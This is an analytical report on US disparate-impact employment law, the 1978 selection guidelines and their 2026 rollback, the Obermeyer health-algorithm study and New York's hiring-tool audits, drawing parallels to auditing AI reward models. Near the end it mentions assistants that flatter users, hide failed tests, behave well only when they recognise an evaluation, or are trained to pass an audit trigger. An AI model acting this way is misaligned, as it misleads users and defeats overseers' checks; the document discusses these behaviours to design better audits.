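Sample size is less of a problem in AI, because a developer can put thousands of questions to a model. At that scale almost any difference is statistically significant, so the ratio is more informative. But the ratio depends on whether one counts answers or refusals. Suppose an assistant answers 98% of medical questions in standard English and 90% of the same questions in a dialect. The ratio of answer rates is 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule. The refusal rates are 2% and 10%, so the assistant refuses speakers of the dialect five times as often.

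Whether a test passes can also depend on how selective the employer is. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves with the same spread and averages half a standard deviation apart. An employer who accepts 90% of the higher-scoring group will accept 78% of the other, a ratio of 0.87. One who accepts only 10% of the higher-scoring group will accept 3.7% of the other, a ratio of 0.37. The same applies to best-of-n sampling, where a difference in a reward model's scores that hardly matters when a developer discards only the worst answers can decide nearly every case when the developer keeps one answer in 64.

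An overall ratio can hide a faulty part of the process. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 80% of white candidates and 54% of Black candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this result did not excuse the test, because Title VII also protected the people who had failed it. Skywork-8B's overall bias score hid its gender bias in a similar way.

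### What counts as validation

An employer whose test has an adverse impact can defend it with any of the three kinds of validity evidence, and the Guidelines set conditions for each.

Under the *29 CFR Part 1607 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, an employer planning a criterion-related study first decides whether it is technically feasible, including whether enough people are available to make it meaningful. The measures of performance must reflect important work behaviour, and the people studied should resemble the applicants. The correlation between test scores and performance normally has to be significant at the 5% level, but significance may not be enough. The agencies may still object if a very large study finds a tiny correlation for a test with a large adverse impact.

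Under the Guidelines, an employer cannot rely on content evidence alone to validate a test of intelligence, personality, judgement or leadership, because those qualities are inferred. An employer could therefore use content evidence to defend an assessment centre's exercises as samples of a manager's work, but would need other evidence to defend its leadership scores.

An employer relying on construct evidence has to show both that the test measures a characteristic, such as conscientiousness, and that the characteristic matters for doing the job well. The Guidelines warn that this takes a series of studies, normally including a criterion-related study.

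National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes the Guidelines as a safe harbour. The business necessity defence comes from the statute, but the Guidelines gave employers an official method for proving it, and courts had long accepted that method.

### What psychologists consider out of date

The agencies haven't substantially revised the Guidelines since 1978. The Guidelines cite the 1974 edition of the psychologists' Standards, which the profession has since replaced three times. They also keep the three kinds of validity separate, which the Standards no longer do. This hurts employers who have partial evidence of each kind, because the evidence might make a good case together but each part may fail on its own.

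The Guidelines also reflect the older belief that an employer generally needs local evidence. An employer can use a study from elsewhere only under strict conditions, such as showing that the two jobs involve largely the same work. Psychologists who accept validity generalisation consider this wasteful. If employers each study 70 workers with a test whose true correlation is 0.25, an observed correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be significant. About 45% of the employers would therefore fail to validate the test, even though it works equally well for all of them.

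But validity often varies between workplaces, and an employer who relies on an average from other workplaces won't find out if the test fails in its own. A better rule might let employers combine a small local study with the published evidence.

Despite these criticisms, SIOP, the psychologists' professional society, strongly opposes rescinding the Guidelines and asks for a modern replacement if they are rescinded (*The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, 2025). It warns that "merit" could otherwise mean whatever an individual manager believes it to mean. SIOP also states that well-designed selection can raise productivity by 20–50%, and cites the 2022 re-estimate for research "spanning 85 years". That is the period covered by Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review. The re-estimate lowered that review's validity figures, so the productivity claim needs new support.

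### Throwing away a test because of its results

In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters examinations for promotion to lieutenant and captain. A specialist company had designed them after interviewing and observing the city's fire officers. On the lieutenants' examination, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with six of 19 Black candidates and three of 15 Hispanic candidates. The Black pass rate was therefore 0.54 times the white rate, and the Hispanic pass rate was 0.34 times the white rate. When the city's promotion rules were applied to the results, all the candidates eligible for the eight vacancies were white.

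The city feared that minority firefighters would sue, so it discarded the results. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had done well sued instead. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. The city had rejected the results because of the candidates' race, which it could do only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. Failing the four-fifths rule was not enough, because it addressed only the first step of such a case. The city also needed strong evidence that the examinations were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative. The company had offered the city information about the examinations' validity, but the city had not accepted.

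The majority added that employers may consider how to make a test fair for everyone before they give it. But New Haven could not wait until it saw the results to decide whether the test counted.

A developer can make New Haven's mistake with a safety test. If a new model does badly, staff may object that the questions are ambiguous, although they would have accepted a good score on the same questions. The objection may be correct, as it often is with benchmarks, but setting the pass mark and checking the questions before seeing the score leaves less room for bias.

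### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the *Ricci* majority but wrote separately that the Court had postponed deciding whether disparate-impact law conflicts with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. He argued that the law pushes employers to consider race, while the guarantee generally forbids government from treating people differently by race. The Trump administration has adopted this argument. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directed agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact liability. National Law Review reports that the EEOC stopped and, on 4 June 2026, adopted an enforcement plan that formally prioritized intentional discrimination.

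In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether the disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. The office answered on 9 June that they were not. It did not declare all disparate-impact liability unconstitutional, as some reports suggested. It kept a narrower version, in which unequal results serve as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, with three limits:

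- The employer needs to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and diploma requirements are presumed to be job-related.
- The worker must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity.
- The worker must also identify an alternative that would reduce the disparity and work equally well, including in cost.

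The Office of Legal Counsel also objected to the amount of paperwork. It counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements for criterion-related studies, 19 for content studies and 25 for construct studies. An employer needs to meet only the requirements for the kind of study it uses. The requirements include a full description of the performance measures, the averages and spreads of scores, and any statistical corrections for unreliability or range restriction.

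A competent researcher would record most of this anyway. The Guidelines also require employers to report uncorrected correlations alongside corrected ones, the practice that made the 2022 re-estimate possible. But a company with 60 employees has no research staff and may have too few people in any one job for a meaningful study. The office's complaint is strongest for such employers, so it would support a simpler procedure for small firms better than a presumption that covers every employer.

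The office argues more broadly that employers faced with these demands will avoid liability by adjusting their results until the groups' results are even. This is a version of Goodhart's law. In the example of 60 hires, moving six jobs brings the ratio above 0.8 without making the test any better at predicting performance. *Ricci* shows that employers do face this pressure, but also that courts already punish those who give in to it without strong evidence.

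The office presumes that diploma requirements and aptitude tests are job-related, which fits poorly with *Griggs*. Duke Power lost that case because it required a diploma and a general intelligence test without evidence that either predicted performance. The office responds that Duke Power's history of segregation created at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. That may be true of the company, but the Supreme Court based its decision on the consequences of the requirements and accepted the finding that the company had not intended to discriminate.

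### What has changed and what is only planned

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the federal government, acted first. It issued an interim final rule that removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations, with 60 days for public comment. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, the rule took effect on 31 July. Federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed methods based on a sound job analysis, but the government dropped the rules that used adverse impact to trigger a detailed validity study.

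The EEOC has split its own withdrawal into two parts. In its agenda, it planned to issue a final rule in November 2026, effective in January 2027, ending the interpretive part, which covers how to validate a test. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep validation documents and records of selection by race, sex and ethnicity. The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) helps explain the split. Under Title VII, the EEOC can make binding regulations only about procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Its advice on validation was an interpretation of the statute. An agency can generally withdraw an interpretation without asking for public comment, but usually has to ask for comment before changing a binding record-keeping rule.

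By October the EEOC had sent the rescission to the White House for review, as Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency does not appear to have published a final rule by early December.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Justice Department opinion | Issued on 9 June; does not bind courts |
| Guidelines in federal personnel rules | References removed from 31 July by an interim final rule |
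| EEOC's guidance on validation | Withdrawal under White House review in October; apparently not final |
| EEOC's record-keeping rules for selection | Withdrawal planned; requires public comment |
| Annual workforce reports to the EEOC | Proposal to end them approved on 21 July; comments closed on 24 August |
| Title VII and the 1991 Act | Unchanged |

The workforce reports help people notice disparities. Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to report their workers' race and sex by type of job. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement, with its only Democrat opposed. Lucas argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify their staff. The EEOC has estimated that they take employers 5.2 million hours and cost $273 million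 a year. Critics replied that the agency would lose a tool for finding patterns that individual complaints don't reveal.

Other agencies have also abandoned disparate impact. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department will now treat school policies as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. The Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

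### The critics' answers and the law that remains

On 1 July a group of former EEOC officials, including the former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply to the Justice Department. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports their main arguments. They argue that since 1964 Title VII has banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the employer's motive. They add that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion in *Ricci*, and that the Justice Department offered no evidence that the established interpretation pushes employers into decisions based on race. The department also relied on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 case about the deliberate use of race in drawing electoral districts, which the former officials consider too different to guide employment law.

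Their argument about the statute is stronger. In 1991 Congress placed the burden of proving job-relatedness on the employer, and a presumption that most tests are job-related would shift much of that burden back to the worker. The outcome of the constitutional argument is harder to predict. In *Callais* the Supreme Court narrowed a different law about unequal results to cases where the facts strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and it could do the same to Title VII.

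Until it does, the opinion changes what federal agencies do more than what the law requires. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that the opinion cannot protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement. Workers can still sue under Title VII, and several states and cities have disparate-impact rules, some of which require audits of automated hiring tools. Courts may also keep using the Guidelines' principles after the EEOC withdraws them. Experts quoted by Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, advise employers not to abandon their validation studies or adverse-impact analysis.

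Rescission could leave employers worse off. If a worker showed that a test had a disparate impact, the employer would still have to prove that the test was job-related, but without an official method for doing so. SIOP likewise warns that defending a test would become more uncertain.

The former officials also called disparate-impact law one of the few legal guardrails on automated decision systems. An employer may not know why a machine-learning tool rejects an applicant, and it makes little sense to ask what the tool intended, but a rule based on results can still apply to it.

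### A trigger for a trained objective

Under *Griggs*, a worker can challenge a test without explaining how it works. She compares the pass rates of different groups, and if the disparity is large enough, the employer has to justify the test. This puts the burden on the party that chose the test and holds the records. People outside an AI company are in much the same position as the worker, because they cannot inspect a reward model but can often count how frequently the assistant behaves in a given way.

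Unequal results between groups are an obvious trigger for AI too, and they sometimes reveal that developers trained a system on the wrong target. They cannot be the only trigger. An employer who hired by tossing a coin would treat every group alike and would never have to defend the coin. Similarly, a reward that favours flattery may harm all groups of users equally. Other counts could set off a demand for evidence:

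| Trigger | Who could count it | What the developer would then have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's accuracy falls below four-fifths of its usual level when users state a wrong opinion | Anyone who can use the assistant | That the reward does not favour agreement for its own sake |
| The assistant misbehaves much more often in ordinary work than in tests | An auditor with access to samples of real use | That the test scores still say something about ordinary work |
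| Experts find more errors in a new version although its reward is higher | An auditor with the answers and their scores | That the reward still measures quality |

Naveed and Fain's experiment suggests how the first trigger would work. When a user pushed for a wrong answer, the ordinary version of their model was only 0.73 times as accurate as the version that put accuracy first. They compared versions of a model under the same pressure, which isn't quite the test in the table, but a gap this large would justify asking the developer for an explanation.

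The number of questions matters here as it does in hiring. If an assistant's true accuracy is 80% with or without a stated opinion, a test with 20 questions of each kind will put the ratio below 0.8 about 8% of the time. With 500 of each, that would almost never happen. False alarms also do limited harm if a ratio below 0.8 only requires the developer to provide evidence. An assistant might do worse in one condition because the questions in that condition were harder, and the developer could show that the gap disappears when the questions are matched for difficulty.

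A developer could also train the assistant on the trigger, which might raise the ratio even though the reward still favored agreement. Auditors would therefore need to keep changing the questions, and the second step would have to cover the reward as well as the assistant's answers.

The comparison with hiring is weakest on who would bring the case. Private lawsuits still enforce disparate-impact law now that federal agencies have stopped, but they depend on people who know they have lost something. A rejected applicant knows she did not get the job and has a reason to find out why, but a user whose business plan ChatGPT praised too warmly may never learn that a more honest answer was possible. To challenge a trained objective, someone would need both the right to examine samples of an assistant's work and a reason to look for faults.

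### How such a check depends on politics

The federal system for enforcing the 1978 Guidelines lasted more than four decades, then weakened within about 18 months. An executive order stopped enforcement, a legal opinion attacked disparate-impact theory, and the EEOC planned to withdraw its validation guidance, which did not require a vote in Congress. Each measure had a different legal basis, and the statute has proved the hardest to remove.

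This suggests that a statute should set out the duty to justify a trained objective and the shift in the burden of proof, while the methods of validation should be easier to change. A statute that fixed the psychology of 1978 would also have preserved its faults, whereas SIOP has revised its *Principles* as the evidence changed. Lawmakers could require developers to meet current professional standards without writing those standards into the law. For AI, however, a profession would first have to agree on standards, and researchers have only recently begun to propose frameworks for validating benchmarks.

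Such standards could also come under political pressure, especially if the companies they govern paid for the work. The triggers are open to dispute because someone has to decide which differences count. One government might ask developers to explain lower accuracy for speakers of a dialect, and the next might consider that comparison an improper use of group identity. A trigger based on false answers or unauthorised actions would probably face less opposition, although politicians can also disagree about which answers are false.

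The EEOC's plans would end the annual workforce reports and the federal duty to keep selection data by group. Workers could still sue over disparities, but they may no longer be able to document them. A law on trained objectives would need to require developers to keep samples of an assistant's answers, the reward scores for those answers and the results of earlier checks. Without these records, an outsider might notice that an assistant had become less accurate but could not show that the reward was the cause.

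## A health-care algorithm and New York's hiring audits: what group differences reveal about a trained system

Under US employment law, unequal results between groups are a reason to examine a test but don't prove it is faulty. How much they reveal about a trained system depends on what people compare. In 2019 researchers compared Black and white patients who had received the same risk score from a health-care algorithm, and found that its developers had trained it on the wrong target. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to compare how hiring software treats different groups, but an employer can meet every requirement without learning whether the software picks good workers.

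### A health score based on cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems use software to choose who gets a place. Developers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most, and they measured need by training the software to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year. By industry estimates, tools of this type assess about 200 million Americans a year.

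In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these tools at a large academic hospital. They had access, rare for outsiders, to its scores, the insurance data behind them, and the patients' later costs and medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

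At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and more anaemia than white patients with the same scores. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get a place.

Yet the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a validation study that used cost as its criterion would have found almost nothing wrong. Among patients with a median score, costs in the following year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

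The fault was in using cost as the criterion for need. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients because they received less care. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some Black patients may have lacked transport or time off from work and family, that some distrusted doctors, and that some doctors treated them differently. Cost was a deficient measure of need because it left out untreated illness, and it was contaminated because it also reflected how easily a patient could get care.

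### Changing the target

To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers ran a simulation. They replaced the healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of automatically identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on patients' actual health during the year, data no algorithm could have had in advance.

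They also trained three new algorithms that differed only in their target. The table describes the patients each one placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

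Training on chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share. The other columns vary by less than five percentage points, so a developer who looked only at predictive accuracy would have thought the three algorithms were similar. But the patients with the most conditions account for less of the spending, so a hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money might prefer to predict avoidable costs.

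Human review did little to correct the fault. Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. If they had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same kind of model and the same input data, and still left out race.

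### A failure of construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many unfair outcomes from computer systems come from a mismatch between a construct and its measure. They find four weaknesses in the use of cost to measure need:

- substantive: cost reflects access to care as well as health;
- discriminant: the scores were related to race in a way that need does not explain;
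- predictive: Black and white patients with the same predicted cost differed in health;
- consequential: using the scores made existing health inequalities worse.

Part of the researchers' discriminant evidence is weak. They find it surprising that only 18% of the selected patients were Black, given how much worse Black Americans' health is on average. But Black patients made up 12% of the sample, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. An auditor who compared selection rates would have calculated a ratio of 0.63 for white patients and concluded that the algorithm was unfair to them. The researchers found the real fault only when they compared a separate measure of health between Black and white patients with the same score.

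That separate measure probably has a milder form of the same fault. Doctors can diagnose chronic conditions only in people they see, so medical records may also understate illness among people with less access to care. If so, the true gap was larger than the one the researchers found.

### What a New York audit has to contain

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or classifies applicants and substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city before using the tool.

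The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool produces scores, the share that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as under the federal four-fifths rule, to get its impact ratio. The auditor does this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

New York sets no pass mark for these ratios. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no specific action if the results are bad, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit doesn't have to include evidence that the tool predicts job performance. Under the 1978 federal Guidelines, an employer with a low ratio had to produce such evidence.

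Counting who scores above the median can also miss a gap between groups, because the same difference in scores produces a much lower ratio of selection rates when an employer interviews only the top few applicants.

The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, which can create a gap that exists at none of them or hide a real one. Suppose one employer invites 50% of its applicants to interview and another invites 10%, and each treats men and women alike. If 80% of the men but only 20% of the women apply to the first employer, the pooled rates are 42% for men and 18% for women, a ratio of 0.43.

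An employer without enough data of its own can use invented test data, for which the city sets no requirements. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found audits in which the applicants' scores came from a random-number generator. Such an audit doesn't measure the tool, and equal results across groups are not evidence that the tool is valid, since hiring by coin toss would also produce them.

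### What employers published and the city checked

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116, and 53% of them contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), found that 96% of the individual ratios in 13 audit reports were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because an audit contains many ratios. If each audit had 20 ratios, and each ratio independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will come from groups too small for the ratio to be informative.

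Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if every unidentified applicant belonged to the group in question. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that unidentified applicants were distributed like the identified ones.

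Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates. The rest may not have broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide that their software falls outside it. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this uncertainty. The published audits are probably also skewed towards favourable results, since a company's lawyers may advise that publishing evidence of discrimination is riskier than breaking the audit law.

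The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. That department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same audits. The department agreed to most of the recommended changes. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

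An enforcement agency that relies on complaints will struggle here even if every call reaches it, because a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether software scored her, let alone whether the audit used invented data.

### The Workday lawsuit and newer laws

Private lawsuits can go further than an audit, because a court can order a company to hand over evidence. In the best-known case about hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's software had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join his age-discrimination claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward,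 putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to reject wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The case concerns three features that two companies built and trained on different data. Each employer chooses whether to use them and how to set them up. The judge will hear the motion to break up the age group on 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

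Workday's point about settings is serious, because differences between employers could produce a gap in pooled results. But the plaintiffs can reply that a fault in a shared scoring model would affect applicants to many employers at once, and that no single employer would have enough data to detect it. After more than three years, the parties are still mainly disputing who may sue together, and the court has yet to decide whether the scores were related to the jobs.

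Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes newer laws in Illinois and Connecticut. Since January 2026 Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postal codes as a stand-in for a protected group. Employers must also tell workers when they use AI, but the state has postponed the detailed rules. From October 2027 Connecticut will require employers to disclose a tool's purpose, the data it uses and where that data comes from. The law also prevents employers from citing their use of an automated tool as a defence against discrimination claims, although courts may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. Mills gives October 2026 as the date for the rule on that defence.

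Connecticut's notices, like New York's audits, don't have to show that the scores predict performance. The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring this, since it classes recruitment software as high-risk and sets requirements for accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

### Do machine-scored applications and interviews predict performance?

Michael Campion, one of the five editors who reopened the debate over personality tests, is much more optimistic about machine scoring. In *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (2025), he reviews nearly 20 studies published since 2016, some of which he co-wrote. In these studies, software scored applications and recorded interviews about as consistently as trained people did. Its scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.60, as closely as two people's ratings correlated with each other.

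The software also predicted job performance and staff turnover in jobs ranging from call-centre work to management. Campion compares the strength of prediction with that of mental ability tests, which he puts at about 0.20 before correction and 0.40 after. If supervisors' ratings have a reliability of 0.6, correcting for their unreliability raises 0.20 only to 0.26. Reaching 0.40 also requires assuming that scores varied only about 61% as much among the people hired as among all applicants. Sackett and colleagues objected to assumptions of this kind in their 2022 re-estimate. The uncorrected 0.20 is a safer guide to what these tools have shown so far.

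The evidence is weaker for software that infers personality from someone's words. Its scores correlate with personality questionnaires, but Campion found no evidence yet that the software's scores predict performance.

He also reports that machine scoring did not widen the gaps between groups and sometimes narrowed them slightly. But he goes too far in claiming that machine learning is incapable of subjectivity and bias, because a model trained to reproduce supervisors' ratings can reproduce their prejudices very consistently. Obermeyer and colleagues give hiring algorithms as another example of the problem they describe, because race and gender affect the ratings and decisions these algorithms learn to predict.

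An employer can also learn little from these studies about a product that nobody has studied independently. The employer would still need to compare the product's scores with its workers' later performance.

### What a gap between groups can mean

A score can be divided into the construct it is supposed to measure and an error. The difference between two groups' average scores then has two parts:

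gap in scores = gap in the construct + gap in errors

An auditor who sees only the scores can calculate the gap between groups but can't tell how much of it is a real difference and how much is measurement error. A five-point gap could be entirely real, entirely error, or a mixture. No gap could mean that the measure is fair, or that an error has cancelled out a real difference. The hospital's algorithm produced only a small gap, with Black patients on average at the 52nd percentile of scores and white patients at the 50th. Yet Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients.

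Jacobs and Wallach discuss a harder example, a statistical model that rates teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. It consistently gave lower ratings to teachers at schools with more poor and non-white pupils. They think it far more likely that this reflected inequality between the schools than that effective teachers had chosen to work elsewhere. They also mention an experienced New York teacher whose rating on a model of this kind rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in one year. Such a jump is strong evidence of random error, but random error alone wouldn't consistently favour one type of school. A better test would be to follow teachers who change schools. If their ratings change to match those of their new colleagues, the model is probably measuring the school.

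Two reasonable definitions of fairness can conflict even when everyone agrees on the facts. US courts have used a score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. The company that made it replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups.

Both statements can be true. Suppose police later rearrest 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B. The tool labels 50 people in group A high-risk, of whom police rearrest 30, and 20 people in group B, of whom police rearrest 12. In both groups, 60% of the people labeled high-risk are rearrested, and the tool identifies 60% of those rearrested. But among people who are not rearrested, it wrongly labels 20 of 50 in group A (40%) and 8 of 80 in group B (10%) as high-risk. Jacobs and Wallach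 argue that choosing between these standards is a decision about values, and that presenting it as mathematics hides this from the people it affects.

COMPAS has the same problem as the hospital's algorithm, because its makers defined reoffending as a new arrest. If police watch one group more closely than another, the score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still be wrong about how likely people are to commit crimes.

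### Group comparisons for an AI assistant

A developer can remove much of this ambiguity by giving an assistant several versions of the same task. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) suggests testing medical advice with two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. The construct gap in the equation is then zero, so any consistent difference in the advice comes from the adviser. The paper warns that few aspects of a person's background are as easy to change as a name, so such tests may underestimate discrimination.

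This method is well suited to detecting uneven treatment of users and languages. A developer could ask an assistant the same 1,000 medical questions in English and Swahili, have doctors grade the answers, and compare the reward model's scores for English and Swahili answers that the doctors rated equally good. If the answers are worse in Swahili, the assistant may have learned less from Swahili text. If the reward model also gives lower scores to equally good Swahili answers, the trained objective is at fault, and further training could make the assistant worse. Someone would have to check the translations first, since a badly translated question is harder to answer.

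Topics are harder to compare. If an assistant criticises one party's tax plan more than another's, it may be biased, or one plan may have more mistakes. Swapping the parties' names and leaving the plans unchanged would let the developer test only the effect of the names.

Comparing groups of users would miss any fault that affects them all equally, such as a reward for flattery in every language, because equal errors cancel out. It would also miss an assistant that hides failed tests from all its users, or behaves well only when it recognises an evaluation. A developer can close a gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off. If an assistant answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 60% in Swahili, lowering the English figure to 60% makes the ratio between them a perfect 1. Developers should therefore report each group's accuracy as well as the ratio.

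The method that exposed the hospital's algorithm can detect some of these shared faults if the developer compares groups of answers instead of groups of users. Obermeyer and colleagues took patients with the same score and compared their health using a separate measure. A developer could take short and long answers with the same reward and ask experts to check them for serious errors. If 12% of the short answers and 30% of the long ones contain a serious error, the reward for long answers is too high, whoever receives them. The same comparison would work for flattering and neutral answers, or for claims that raters could and could not check quickly.

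The experts' count has to be independent of the reward. An AI judge that also scores long answers higher might miss the errors in them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) uses Jacobs and Wallach's account of validity to examine whether scores from language-model judges measure what they are supposed to. Even with an independent count, these comparisons would not reveal a fault present to the same degree in every answer, such as an overconfident tone.
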